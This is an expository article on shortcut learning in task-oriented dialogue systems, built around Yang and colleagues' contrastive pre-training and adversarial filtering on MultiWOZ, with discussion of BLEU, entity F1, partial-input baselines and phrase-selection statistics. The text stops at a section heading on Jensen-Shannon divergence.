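# Contrastive Learning and Adversarial Filtering as Remedies for Shortcut Learning in Dialogue Models

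## How a task-oriented dialogue system works and how it is scored

A task-oriented dialogue system is a program that helps a user complete a task, such as booking a hotel or finding a train, by holding a conversation and consulting a database. Developers usually train such a system on recorded conversations. If the conversations are few and similar, the system can learn shortcuts, which are rules that predict the right answer in the training data but fail when the data change, because they are not based on what the task is about. For example, the system might associate the phrase "I need to" with the answer "Cambridge", regardless of what the user needs.

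*Robust Task-Oriented Dialogue Generation with Contrastive Pre-training and Adversarial Filtering* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) combines two remedies for shortcut learning and applies them to MultiWOZ, a dataset of about 10,000 written dialogues. Its contrastive learning trains the part of the model that reads text to ignore suspect phrases, and its adversarial filtering removes the training examples that simple classifiers already get right. The results depend on how a task-oriented dialogue system turns a request into a reply, and on two scores, BLEU and entity F1, that compare its replies with human ones.

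### From a request to a reply

When a user types "I need a four-star hotel in the centre with free wifi," a task-oriented dialogue system has to work out what the user wants, decide what to do, and put the answer into words. Older systems used a separate component for each step. SimpleTOD, which Hosseini-Asl, McCann and colleagues (2020) presented in *A Simple Language Model for Task-Oriented Dialogue*, uses one language model for all three. It is a convenient example because it writes out every intermediate step as text.

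The model reads the conversation so far and writes a belief state, which is a list of the user's requirements in the form (domain, slot, value). A slot is an attribute such as price or area. Here the list would be (hotel, stars, 4), (hotel, area, centre) and (hotel, internet, yes). Ordinary program code turns the list into a database query, and the database returns every row that fits. Suppose two invented hotels fit, Mill House and Park Lodge, both cheap. SimpleTOD receives only a summary of these rows, chiefly the number of matches, and then writes the actions it will take, such as telling the user a hotel's name.

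The model writes the reply last, in delexicalised form, with placeholders for entities: "[hotel_name] is a [hotel_pricerange] hotel in the [hotel_area]." An entity is a database value that appears in a reply, such as a hotel's name, price range or area. The system then fills the placeholders from the belief state and a matching database row, and the user reads "Mill House is a cheap hotel in the centre."

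Delexicalising shrinks the vocabulary because the model can learn one sentence pattern for all hotels. It also separates the wording of a reply from the choice of entities, and Yang and colleagues built their system around this separation.

### MultiWOZ and its repetitive language

*MultiWOZ* (Budzianowski, Wen and colleagues, 2018) contains 10,438 conversations between a tourist and a clerk at an information centre in Cambridge, England. The conversations cover restaurants, hotels, attractions, trains, taxis, hospitals and the police, and 7,032 of them span more than one of these domains. "WOZ" stands for Wizard of Oz, a set-up in which a person plays the part of the machine. 1,249 crowd workers took part, some as users and some as "wizards".

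The worker playing the user received a goal, which software had generated by drawing slots and values at random from the database and turning them into English with fixed rules. This produced instructions like "The hotel should include free wifi and should have a star of 4." The worker saw the goal in parts as the conversation went on. The wizard entered the user's requirements into a web form, which queried the database, and then either asked for more details or answered from the results. Wizards chose their own replies. *Where is the context?* (2020) contrasts this with another collection method, in which a schema fixes the content of each turn and workers only paraphrase it.

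This procedure encourages repetition because every user works from a written prompt that already supplies much of the wording, and the prompts all draw on the same short list of slots. Users also tend to follow the same steps: they state a need, narrow it down, book, ask for the reference number and say thank you. Eric, Krishnan and colleagues (2017) noticed the effect in *Key-Value Retrieval Networks for Task-Oriented Dialogue*, when they used a similar method to collect conversations between drivers and an in-car assistant. Prompts that spelled out the values to ask for sometimes led to "more mechanical" exchanges, so for about 1,500 dialogues they showed people a picture of a task, had them speak a command aloud, and used the transcript as the opening line.

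A dataset can have a large vocabulary and still use only a small stock of opening phrases. Budzianowski and colleagues call MultiWOZ, their own dataset, linguistically rich, and count 23,689 distinct tokens (words, numbers and codes) in its training part, against 2,842 in the in-car dataset. But MultiWOZ has almost fifteen times as much text, and its tokens include booking references, postcodes and train numbers, many of which may occur only once.

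The content repeats as well. Nekvinda and Dušek (2021), in *Shades of BLEU, Flavours of Success*, found that the goals behind 174 of the 1,000 test dialogues also appear in the training or validation data. Every slot-value pair in the test dialogues also appears in the rest of the dataset. Some values are much more common than others. Qian, Beirami and colleagues (2021), in *Annotation Inconsistency and Entity Bias in MultiWOZ*, found that "cambridge" is the destination in half of the dialogues about trains, although there are 13 destinations. Yang and colleagues report in the preprint of their study that, across all domains, the ten most frequent entities make up about 64% of entity occurrences in the system's replies.

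Later releases corrected many labels but left the conversations largely unchanged. Yang and colleagues used version 2.2, which corrected about 17% of the belief-state labels.

### Two scores: BLEU and entity F1

To test a system on MultiWOZ, researchers usually give it a recorded conversation up to some point, have it write the next reply, and compare that reply with the wizard's, which is called the reference.

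BLEU, a score that comes from machine translation, measures overlap in wording. For each length *n* from one to four, it takes the share of the system's n-grams (sequences of *n* consecutive words) that also occur in the reference. With *p*₁ to *p*₄ for these shares, the score is

$$\text{BLEU} = 100 \times \text{BP} \times (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}$$

where BP is a penalty that lowers the score of replies shorter than the reference and otherwise equals 1.

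Suppose the user asks where Mill House is and the reference reply is "the hotel is in the centre of town". One system wrongly answers "the hotel is in the north of town". Seven of its eight words match, as do five of its seven word pairs, three of its six trigrams and two of its five four-word sequences. The product of these fractions is exactly 1/8, its fourth root is 0.595, and the reply scores 59.5. A second system correctly answers "it is a central hotel", but only two of its five words match and none of its word pairs do, so it scores 0. Scoring scripts commonly pool the counts over the whole test set, so a single zero does little damage, but replies worded like the reference still tend to score higher.

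Entity F1 ignores wording and looks only at entities. Precision is the share of the system's entities that the reference also contains, recall is the share of the reference's entities that the system produced, and F1 is their harmonic mean. With *TP* for the entities that match, *FP* for those that only the system has and *FN* for those that only the reference has,

$$F_1 = 100 \times \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

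For the same hotel request, the wizard wrote "Mill House is a cheap hotel in the centre", which contains three entities. The system writes "Park Lodge is in the centre", which contains two. One entity matches (centre), one is extra (Park Lodge) and two are missing (Mill House, cheap), so F1 is 2/5, or 40%. In the next turn, both replies confirm a booking for Monday, so their only entity matches. Entity F1 is a micro-average, so it adds up the counts over all replies before dividing. The two turns together score 4/7, or 57.1%, whereas averaging their separate scores would give 70%.

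Park Lodge, though, met all the user's requirements. Entity F1 still penalises the system twice, once for naming Park Lodge and once for leaving out the hotel the wizard happened to pick. *Retrieve & Memorize* (2021) describes the general problem as a one-to-many property of conversation, meaning that the same context allows several good actions and replies, while most datasets record just one.

Eric and colleagues asked a second group of workers to write the assistant's replies for their in-car test set, then scored those replies as if a system had produced them. The workers scored 13.5 on BLEU and 60.7 on entity F1, while the best neural network in the study scored 13.2 and 48.0. The network nearly matched the workers on BLEU, but in live conversations human judges rated it 3.09 out of 5 for humanlikeness and rated people 4.04.

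Wu, Socher and Xiong (2019), in *Global-to-local Memory Pointer Networks for Task-Oriented Dialogue*, concluded from such figures that entity F1 is more informative than BLEU, since people tend to agree on the entities but vary in the wording. Madotto, Wu and Fung (2018), in *Mem2Seq*, defended BLEU, arguing that replies vary less in task-oriented dialogue than in open conversation. The human scores support Wu and colleagues' view, although an entity F1 of 60.7 is still far from full agreement. These scores come from another dataset, so they cannot serve as a ceiling for MultiWOZ, but they do show that an entity F1 of 35 does not mean that 65% of the answers were wrong.

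Another weakness of BLEU on MultiWOZ is that scores from different papers are not directly comparable. Researchers often compute BLEU on delexicalised text, and each team inserts placeholders in its own way. Nekvinda and Dušek found five styles among 13 systems. Of the test replies that contained a placeholder in at least one style, only 17.5% were identical in all five. The benchmark's original measures, Inform and Success, avoid the Park Lodge problem in principle. Inform checks whether the offered entity satisfies the user's goal, and Success also checks whether the system supplied all the details the user asked for. Yang and colleagues reported BLEU and entity F1.

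### The two-part system of Yang and colleagues

Developers now mostly build task-oriented systems on large language models. Chalamalasetti, Hakimov and Schlangen (2025), in *clem*, compared two kinds of design. One has a single large language model run the whole conversation and call the database as a tool, while the other divides the work among several modules. They still took their test tasks from MultiWOZ 2.2. Yang and colleagues' system, from the previous generation, combines two much smaller language models, GPT-2 and BERT, which they trained separately.

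GPT-2 produces text from left to right. Yang and colleagues trained it further to continue a dialogue history with a delexicalised response. SimpleTOD works similarly, but it generates the belief state and actions before the response.

BERT reads a whole text at once and turns it into vectors of numbers, which makes it an encoder. It serves here as the entity predictor, the component that chooses which entity, if any, belongs at each position of the reply. Write the dialogue history as the words *x*₁ to *xₙ* and the delexicalised response as *y*₁ to *yₘ*. At position *t* the predictor's input is the history followed by the part of the response that comes before that position:

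$$\bar{D}_t = [x_1, \dots, x_n,\; y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}]$$

BERT encodes this input. One vector, *h*, which BERT produces at a special marker at the start of the text, serves as the representation of the whole. A linear layer *g* turns *h* into one score for each possible label, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$z = g(h), \qquad P_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

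The labels are the entities in a fixed list, plus one that means "no entity". In the response "[hotel_name] is in the [hotel_area]", the right labels are Mill House, then "no entity" three times, then centre. A response of *m* words yields *m* training examples, and most of them must have the label "no entity", since most words in a reply are ordinary. At test time, GPT-2 first writes a response, then BERT picks the most probable label at each position, and the chosen entities replace the placeholders.

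Yang and colleagues' preprint states the general problem as generating a reply from the dialogue history and a knowledge base, but its formula for the predictor's input contains no database rows. The knowledge base enters the predictor only as the list of labels. When a user asks for a four-star hotel in the centre, the input contains no information about which hotels have four stars, so the predictor must rely on what it learned from the training dialogues about which names tend to follow which words. Because the list is fixed, the predictor also can never name an entity outside it, which matters when it is tested on a new domain or dataset.

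Yang and colleagues compared their system with four others, all of which draw on the database in some way:

- Mem2Seq, by Madotto and colleagues, stores the dialogue history and the database rows in a memory and at each step either copies a word from there or produces one from its vocabulary.
- GLMP, by Wu and colleagues, first writes a sketch of the reply with tags in place of entities, and then uses learned pointers to copy the entities from the memory.
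- DF-Net, which Qin, Xu and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Dynamic Fusion Network for Multi-Domain End-to-end Task-Oriented Dialog*, adds to GLMP's approach one module that all domains share and one for each domain, and learns how to weight them for each input.
- SimpleTOD, the single language model of the hotel example, learns from labelled belief states and actions as well as from the dialogues.

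The table gives Yang and colleagues' scores on the ordinary MultiWOZ test set, averaged over five runs. The undebiased model is their two-part system without contrastive training or filtering. They adapted its BERT to the domain in the usual way, by training it to predict hidden words.

| System | Entity F1 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Mem2Seq | 23.42 | 4.53 |
| GLMP | 33.79 | 6.22 |
| DF-Net | 35.73 | 7.01 |
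| SimpleTOD | 35.80 | 20.20 |
| Undebiased model | 36.74 | 21.05 |

The undebiased model scores slightly higher than SimpleTOD on both measures, although its entity predictor is given no database rows. Nekvinda and Dušek had noted that a system could in theory memorise the whole database during training and bypass it afterwards, because the test dialogues contain no unseen values. A high entity F1 on this test set is therefore weak evidence that a model found its answer by matching the user's requirements to the database.

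## What counts as a shortcut in dialogue, and how to show that a model uses one

A model can name the right hotel because it matched the request to the database, because that name was common in the training dialogues, or because the user opened with a phrase that often preceded that name in training. Entity F1 is the same in all three cases. To tell them apart, researchers need a testable definition of a shortcut and an experiment that changes the input in a controlled way.

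### A testable definition

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) describes shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions, such as real-world use. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that the field still lacks a unified formal definition. It also presents a causal view, in which a feature is a shortcut if its correlation with the right answer is non-causal, which makes it unreliable once the process that generates the data changes.

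The two views can disagree about dialogue. In MultiWOZ, the word "centre" in a request predicts the names of certain Cambridge hotels. The same prediction would fail in London, so it is a shortcut on the first view. But the user's wish to stay in the centre is a good reason to offer those hotels, so on the causal view the model has learned a legitimate rule and only lacks information about London. A rule that predicts "Cambridge" from "I need to" is a shortcut on both views, because nothing about the phrase makes Cambridge the right answer. The phrase is its spurious cue, the input feature that the shortcut relies on.

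*When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026), a study of robots that follow instructions in words, gives a version that researchers can measure. Let *T* be the task in the instruction, *U* the visual information that the robot needs, *Z* an irrelevant visual cue and *A* the action. In the training data, *T* and *Z* tend to occur together, so their mutual information, which is zero for independent variables, is positive: $I_{\text{train}}(T;Z) > 0$. The intended policy chooses an action from *U* and *T*, whereas a shortcut policy lets *Z* stand in for *T*:

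$$\pi_{\text{intended}}(A \mid U, T), \qquad \pi_{\text{shortcut}}(A \mid U, Z)$$

In a dialogue system, *T* would be the user's request, *U* the database, *Z* a stock phrase and *A* the entity in the reply. Suppose that users who say "I need to" nearly always want a train to Cambridge, and users who say "I'm looking for" nearly always want one to Ely. The intended policy, which uses the request, and the shortcut policy, which uses the stock phrase, then both do well on ordinary test data. Their answers differ only when a tester pairs a phrase with the other destination, as in "I need to get to Ely", where the intended policy answers Ely and the shortcut policy answers Cambridge.

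The robotics study reports how often the robot succeeds in such crossed cases and how often it attempts the task that the cue points to. The second number, the shortcut rate, matters because a model can also fail for reasons unrelated to the cue. If a model answers "Norwich", for example, it is wrong, but probably not because of the phrase.

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a taxonomy of the field's terms, argues that a correlation's strength should not determine whether it is spurious. A phrase that precedes "Cambridge" 60% of the time can be as spurious as one that precedes it 99% of the time, although the stronger correlation is more useful to a model.

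### Useful correlations, memorised entities and noise

A model should learn some correlations. "Cheap" predicts cheap hotels because the user asked for one. Stock phrases can be informative too. When the system has just asked which part of town the user prefers, "I don't care" means it should drop that requirement. "That is all" means it should close the conversation, so the right reply probably contains no entity. Yang and colleagues list both phrases among those with little semantic information, but they concede in the limitations section of the published study that discarding frequent phrases may deprive the model of useful information.

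Memorising entities is a different fault from relying on a phrase. A model that answers "Cambridge" whatever the user says relies only on how often each answer occurred in training and uses no cue in the input, so teaching the encoder to ignore a phrase does not directly correct the fault. To detect it, a tester has to change the entities and keep the phrases the same.

Sensitivity to noise is a different fault from using a shortcut. A model might use the request properly and still fail on "a hotle in the centr" because it has rarely seen such spellings. Its errors would then follow no particular pattern, whereas errors from a shortcut depend on the cue. Garbling the input lowers the score in both cases, so a lower score does not show which fault the model has.

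Training data can also lack a whole type of conversation. In *Oh My Mistake!*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2021) observed that users in MultiWOZ do not change their minds, and added closing turns in which they do, such as a request to move a taxi to a later time. Three dialogue state trackers, the components that record the user's requirements, missed most of the changes even though each new turn explicitly named the domain, the slot and the new value. Adding similar turns to the training data raised joint goal accuracy, the share of turns for which the tracker gets every requirement right, by an average of 1.83 percentage points for one change of mind and 4.90 for changes to two slots. The trackers had never seen a reason to update a value during their original training. They were not following an irrelevant cue, because the old value had come from the user's own request.

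### What a model can do with stock phrases alone

The usual way to look for a shortcut is to hide the part of the input that the task depends on. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes the procedure. The researcher reduces every training and test example to one part of the input, trains a new model from scratch on the reduced training set, and tests it on the reduced test set. If the model scores well, it can predict the answers without the hidden part.

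Yang and colleagues applied this idea to MultiWOZ with SimpleTOD, which is a single language model, and GLMP, which copies entities from a memory. They trained each system once on the full dialogue history and once on a history that kept only frequent phrases. For example, "I need to find a moderately priced hotel" became "I need to".

| System | Input | Entity F1 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleTOD | Full history | 35.80 | 20.20 |
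| SimpleTOD | Frequent phrases only | 34.33 | 19.63 |
| GLMP | Full history | 33.79 | 6.22 |
| GLMP | Frequent phrases only | 32.68 | 6.18 |

SimpleTOD kept 96% of its entity F1 and GLMP kept 97%. Yang and colleagues read through the frequent phrases and judged that 87% contained little semantic information. Most consisted of function words, as in "I'm looking for" and "I would like". They concluded that the data contain shortcuts and that the models had learned to exploit them rather than solve the task through real understanding of language.

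The argument has four steps:

1. Models trained on frequent phrases alone score almost as well as models trained on the full history.
2. The frequent phrases are nearly empty of meaning.
3. Therefore MultiWOZ contains a shortcut that leads from these phrases to the right entities.
4. Therefore a model trained on the full history uses that shortcut.

The scores support the first step, but Yang and colleagues do not state whether they cut down the test examples as well as the training examples. If the test dialogues were complete, the models could still receive "moderately priced" as input, and GPT-2, the language model underlying SimpleTOD, had already learned those words in its earlier training. The description also covers only the dialogue history, although both systems use the database too.

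The claim that the phrases are nearly empty is not fully supported, because it rests on a count of phrases, and 13% of them do carry meaning. If that 13% included phrases like "in the centre", they could have supplied much of the information the models used. A third training run, on the other 87% alone, would have settled this.

Even if every phrase were empty, the scores would not show that the models had learned anything from the phrases. A few entities dominate the replies in MultiWOZ, so a model that ignored the phrases and favoured common entities might also score in the thirties. Measuring what the phrases contribute requires a model that sees no user words at all. Studies of other tasks usually include a similar baseline, the score for always giving the most common answer. Without one, the small drop in score shows that a model can score about 34 on MultiWOZ without reading the request,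 but not whether the phrases or the uneven distribution of entities make this possible.

### From the dataset to the model

The last step of the argument uses results from a model trained only on phrases to draw a conclusion about a model trained on the full history. The full history also includes the request, which the second model may have learned to use.

Researchers have examined this step most closely in natural language inference, a task in which a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. In SNLI, a widely used dataset, crowd workers wrote the hypotheses and left traces of the label in their wording. A model that sees only the hypothesis can therefore predict the label far better than chance, even though the correct label depends on the premise.

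Feng and colleagues accept that a high score for such a model shows that the dataset is "cheatable". This conclusion is about the data and establishes no more than the third step of the argument about MultiWOZ. Their own contribution is the point that a low score does not show that the data are clean, because a shortcut may lie in a combination of parts.

A modified version of SNLI contains a shortcut that a model can use only if it sees both sentences. Every premise and every hypothesis has a code word added, and the combination gives the label: A with B means that the premise implies the hypothesis, A with F means that the two contradict each other, and A with D means neither. A model that sees only one sentence can do no better than chance, but a model that sees both can score 100% without understanding either.

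SNLI itself contains milder cases. A BERT classifier that saw only the hypothesis reached 70.1% accuracy. When Feng and colleagues added the last noun of the premise, accuracy rose to 74.6%, so the model solved 15% of the examples it had got wrong. For the hypothesis "The young boy is crying", adding the noun "camera" led the model to correctly choose contradiction, apparently because children in the training data smile at cameras. A dialogue model could combine cues in the same way, such as a stock phrase and the topic of the previous turn, and a search that checks suspect phrases one at a time might miss the combination.

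In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested directly whether a model uses a shortcut present in its training data. They trained RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, on SNLI. It reached 70% accuracy from the hypothesis alone and 91% from the premise and hypothesis together. They then picked examples that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting model had answered correctly, and rewrote only the premise so that the correct label changed.

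One hypothesis was "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert." In the original premise, the girl walks an ox through a green field, which contradicts the hypothesis. In the edited premise, the ox carries her through the Sahara, so the hypothesis is true. A model that relied only on the wording of the hypothesis would still predict "contradiction".

The full-input model changed its answer correctly 73% of the time, averaged over the six kinds of label change in the 300 edited SNLI examples. Accuracy was lowest, at 42%, when the label changed from an open question to an implication. On 300 further examples from a related task, accuracy was about 75%. Srikanth and Rudinger concluded that a strong partial-input score is an "agnostic warning sign", meaning that a full-input model might be ignoring the context but isn't necessarily doing so.

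Their result does not show that every model avoids shortcuts. In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) replaced the manual edits with random swaps, which let them cover ten datasets. They took examples that a model had labelled as related, replaced each premise with one from an unrelated example, and counted how often the model changed its answer. On MNLI, another inference dataset, fine-tuned models changed their answer only 47% to 82% of the time. On SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which a model finds the answer to a question in a passage, they changed it at least 97% of the time, although models trained on the questions alone also scored highly there. Both datasets contained strong cues, but only the models trained on MNLI relied on them heavily.

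Accuracy can rise even as a model relies less on the input. When Elazar and colleagues added worked examples from MNLI to GPT-3's prompt, its accuracy improved, but the share of swaps that changed its answer fell from 93% with no examples to 62% with three sets. The swap test can also miss a shortcut. A model that only checks whether two sentences share words would pass it easily, since unrelated sentences share few.

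Whether a model uses a cue may depend on whether its training data contained that cue. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) studied benchmarks in which a language model judge reads the log of an AI agent's work and names the step where it went wrong. In one set of 311 logs, the benchmark's makers had inserted the errors, and the agent's written reasoning happened to stop right after the faulty step. Picking the last step with any reasoning therefore gave the right answer 99.7% of the time.

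Xu and Gao then added plausible reasoning after the error, so that the cue pointed to the wrong step. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which had not been trained on these logs, lost 4 and 9 percentage points. Four judges fine-tuned on the benchmark's labels had scored at least 99.7% before the change, and lost between 31 and 99 points. At most 8.4% of the fine-tuned judges' answers moved to the new last step, and their other wrong answers were other steps after the error. These judges depended on the cue even though they rarely chose the step it now pointed to, so a low shortcut rate does not prove that a model doesn't use the shortcut.

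SimpleTOD and GLMP resemble the fine-tuned judges, since both trained on MultiWOZ itself. This makes the last step of Yang and colleagues' argument more plausible than Srikanth and Rudinger's result alone would suggest. The scores also support that step. On SNLI, RoBERTa's accuracy was 21 points higher when it saw the premise, which is already a sign that it used the premise. On MultiWOZ, SimpleTOD's entity F1 was only 1.5 points higher when it saw the whole history.

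But the MultiWOZ scores are low in both conditions, which weakens the comparison. Entity F1 penalises suitable hotels that the human clerk did not pick, so a model could use the request and still score only slightly higher. The full-input model might also have used the request badly, which would keep its score near that of the phrase-only model even if it did not rely on phrases.

Two models can also have similar totals but behave differently. On another benchmark, Xu and Gao found that GPT-4.1 and a simple word-based classifier that saw one step at a time each identified 82 of 163 failures, but only 36 of these were the same. Yang and colleagues report only totals, so their results do not show whether the two versions of SimpleTOD gave the same answers in the same dialogues.

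A direct test would keep the request the same, change the phrase, for example from "I need to" to "I'm looking for", and check whether the entity changes. It would also keep the phrase, change the request from the centre to the north, and check whether the entity stays the same. Yang and colleagues report no such test. Their robustness tests reword, delete or insert text more generally, so a drop in performance can also come from sensitivity to noise.

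### Skewed entities and the unseen-entity test

Yang and colleagues treat the skew towards common entities as a second source of bias, and link it to the first. They write that when a dialogue begins with "I need to", the probability of "Cambridge" is well above chance. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because "Cambridge" is so common in MultiWOZ that it would probably exceed chance after many phrases. A comparison with dialogues that lack the phrase is more informative, and one of their methods for choosing phrases uses it.

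Qian and colleagues measured the skew for each of 31 slots. If a slot has *R* possible values, and *r*ᵢ is the share of the training data that has value *i*, their two measures are

$$\frac{H_1}{H_0} = \sum_{i=1}^{R} r_i \log_R \frac{1}{r_i}, \qquad \frac{H_\infty}{H_0} = \log_R \frac{1}{\max_i r_i}$$

Normalised Shannon entropy and normalised min-entropy both equal 1 if all values are equally common and 0 if only one value occurs. Shannon entropy takes the whole distribution into account, while min-entropy depends only on the most common value. With 13 train destinations and "cambridge" making up half of the occurrences, the normalised min-entropy is log₁₃ 2, or about 0.27. The normalised Shannon entropy is higher, at 0.753, because the other twelve destinations share the remaining half almost equally.

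Hotel parking is the most skewed slot, with a Shannon entropy of 0.217. The hotel internet slot is nearly as skewed, with the value "yes" 10,023 times, "no" 326 times and "free" 9 times. The slots for booking day and number of people in restaurant and hotel bookings are almost evenly distributed, with entropies of up to 0.999. Qian and colleagues suggest that the designers made up days and numbers evenly, while values such as food types follow real-world frequencies.

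A model trained on skewed data can fill in details that the user never gave. In one test dialogue, the user said only that the train should run on a Wednesday. SimpleTOD recorded Wednesday correctly but also added "cambridge" as the destination, which nobody had mentioned. That guess is right about half the time on MultiWOZ, so it often counts as correct on the ordinary test set.

To expose this kind of guessing, Qian and colleagues built a test set in which every entity is new to the model. They kept the dialogues but replaced the values with ones from the Schema-Guided dataset, so that "bridge guest house" became "best western of long beach". On this test set, the joint goal accuracy of a dialogue state tracker based on the language model BART fell from 56.0% to 27.0%. The "29% drop" that the study reports is in percentage points, and amounts to more than half of the tracker's original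 score.

The errors suggest that memorisation is one cause of the drop. In one altered dialogue, the system offers "hotel kings cross" and the user accepts, but the tracker outputs "a and b guest house", a name that appears nowhere in the conversation, when it only had to copy the name from the dialogue. Memorisation may not explain the whole drop, because the new names come from other places and often look different from Cambridge ones, so they may also have been harder to recognise as names of hotels or restaurants.

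The same test would reveal little about whether Yang and colleagues' own system had learned to use the request, because its fixed list of entities would make it fail either way.

Qian and colleagues deliberately left the training data unchanged. They argue that skew is not strictly an error, and that better models should handle it. Skew hurts accuracy on rare values, but it also reflects facts about the world and usually helps a model with little training data. Yang and colleagues instead filtered the training data to flatten the distribution.

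The better choice depends on where the system will be used. At an information desk in Cambridge, "cambridge" is a sensible first guess for a traveller who has not yet named a destination, and the system can ask to confirm it. The guess does harm when it overrides what the traveller said, or when the system is used in another city.

### Other shortcuts in conversation

Visual dialogue, in which a system answers a series of questions about a picture, has a similar weakness. *Visual Dialogue without Vision or Dialogue* (Massiceti, Dokania and colleagues, 2018) matched questions to answers with canonical correlation analysis, a statistical method from 1936 that finds related directions in two sets of data. The resulting system used neither the picture nor the earlier questions and took about two seconds to train. Given 100 candidate answers, it placed the correct one at nearly the same average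 rank as the best neural networks of the time.

The model lagged behind on other measures. It put the correct answer in its top ten 58% of the time, compared with about 72% for the best network. Some of its failures were due to the scoring. Asked whether a woman had long hair, it ranked "No, it is short hair" first, but the scoring accepted only "No", which it ranked 41st. Massiceti and colleagues took their result as a sign that visual dialogue systems may not be learning the intended task. But like Yang and colleagues, they inferred this from a separate model that was given less input.

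In conversational search, a system uses the latest question and the conversation before it to find a relevant passage. Kim and Kim (2022), in *Saving Dense Retriever from Shortcut Dependency in Conversational Search*, removed the latest question and measured how often the right passage still appeared among the first ten results. BM25, a standard keyword-matching formula, kept about 90% of its score, falling from 65.1% to 58.4%. A dense retriever, which compares conversations and passages as vectors, fell from 59.1% to 46.5% when trained without the question.

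Most of what remained came from conversations that stayed on one topic, where the retriever without the question scored 75.5%, close to the 80.8% of the version given the full input. When the topic changed, it scored 30.2%, compared with 50.3% for the full-input version. The earlier conversation is therefore useful while the topic stays the same but misleading once the user changes it.

Kim and Kim also looked at the full-input retriever's performance where the cue fails. They compared it with a system that rewrites the latest question to make sense on its own, then searches with the rewritten version. The retriever was 15 points ahead when the topic stayed the same, but 2.5 points behind when it changed. This comparison is better evidence of reliance on a shortcut than a partial-input score is, because it tests the full-input model itself.

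The retriever had learned by contrastive training to score the right passage for each conversation above passages from other conversations in the batch. Kim and Kim suspected that these wrong passages were too easy to rule out, because the retriever could often do so by topic alone. They added harder ones that an earlier version of the retriever had ranked highly by mistake, and its score after a change of topic rose from 50.3% to 63.0%. Contrastive training can therefore encourage or weaken a shortcut, depending on which examples it compares.

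Larger language models can learn similar shortcuts from sentence structure. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) studied syntactic templates, which are sequences of parts of speech such as adverb, verb, noun. They fine-tuned OLMo-2, a family of open models, on statements that linked pairs of names, such as a place and its country. Each kind of link had its own template, and the wording was neutral, so the sentence structure was a cue to the topic.

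The version with 7 billion parameters completed 92% of the statements correctly in the familiar template and 51% in a template from another subject. Replacing key words with their opposites while keeping the same template lowered accuracy only to 90%. The largest version, with 13 billion parameters, was no more robust, and its accuracy fell from 94% to 40%.

Shaib and colleagues had built the correlation into that data, so the experiment shows that such models can learn it, but not how often ordinary training produces it. They therefore also tested models without this extra training, on tasks from a public collection of instructions. OLMo-2 7B judged the sentiment of tweets with 85% accuracy when given reworded versions of the usual instruction, and with 48% accuracy when given templates borrowed from other tasks. The researchers found signs of the same dependence in GPT-4o.

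## Three ways to choose the phrases a model should ignore

Yang and colleagues use statistics to choose which stock phrases a model should ignore. They score every trigram (three consecutive words, such as "I need to") in the training inputs and delete the top-scoring 10% from a copy of each input. They then use contrastive training to teach BERT, their entity predictor, to represent the original and the shortened copy in nearly the same way.

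One method scores trigrams by how often they occur, another by how strongly they are associated with one entity, and the third by how much their presence changes the distribution of entities. None of these scores depends on what a trigram means, so a high-scoring trigram could be an empty phrase or the words that state the user's request.

### Frequency

The simplest score is a count. Write *N* for the number of training instances and *c*(*w*) for the number whose input contains the trigram *w*. The score is then

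$$p(w) = \frac{c(w)}{N}$$

Each position in a reply is a separate instance, so a phrase in the dialogue history counts twelve times for a twelve-word reply. Phrases from the start of a conversation count again for every later reply, which favours openings like "I need to".

In Yang and colleagues' example, "I need to find a moderately priced hotel" becomes "find a moderately priced hotel". This works only if the trigram "moderately priced hotel" stays off the list. Most distinct trigrams in any text are rare, so the top tenth will include many that are only fairly common. In a dataset full of hotel searches, some of those will describe hotels.

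A frequent phrase may also be useless as a cue. If every entity followed "I need to" in its usual proportion, the phrase would not help a model predict which one came next. The other two scores therefore take the entities into account.

### Mutual information

Mutual information measures how much one variable reveals about another. For a trigram *A* and an entity *B*, Yang and colleagues write it as

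$$I(A;B) = \sum_{A,B} p(A,B)\,\log\frac{p(A \mid B)}{p(A)}$$

Here *p*(*A*,*B*) is the share of instances that have both the trigram and the entity, *p*(*A*) is the share that have the trigram, and *p*(*A*|*B*) is the share of instances with the entity that also have the trigram. The logarithm is positive if the trigram is more common with the entity than overall.

Their algorithm doesn't compute the whole sum. It gives each pair of trigram and entity its own term as a score:

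1. Go through the training instances and keep three tallies: of trigrams, of entities, and of pairs of a trigram and an entity.
2. Compute the term *p*(*A*,*B*) log [*p*(*A*|*B*)/*p*(*A*)] for each pair.
3. Rank the pairs and keep the top 10%.
4. Discard the entities. The trigrams left over are the phrases to delete.

A trigram thus needs only one high-scoring entity to get on the list.

This score is also called local mutual information. *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* (2019) applied it to FEVER, a dataset of claims to check against evidence. Ranking phrases only by how reliably they predict a label would favour rare ones, since a phrase that occurs once predicts its label perfectly. Multiplying by the joint frequency of phrase and label counteracts this. Among two-word phrases, "did not" ranked highest for refuted claims, and 83% of its occurrences were in such claims.

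The correction can also go too far. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, Román Jaimes (2025) computed the same score on SNLI, the inference dataset with three labels. The top phrase for "contradiction" was "in the", although only 42% of its occurrences had that label, not far above the one third expected by chance. It ranked first because it occurred 33,127 times. Replacing the joint frequency with its logarithm moved "nobody is" to the top, and all 1,784 of its occurrences were contradictions. This small change to the formula replaced a list of mostly function words with one full of phrases that matter to the meaning.

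### Jensen-Shannon divergence

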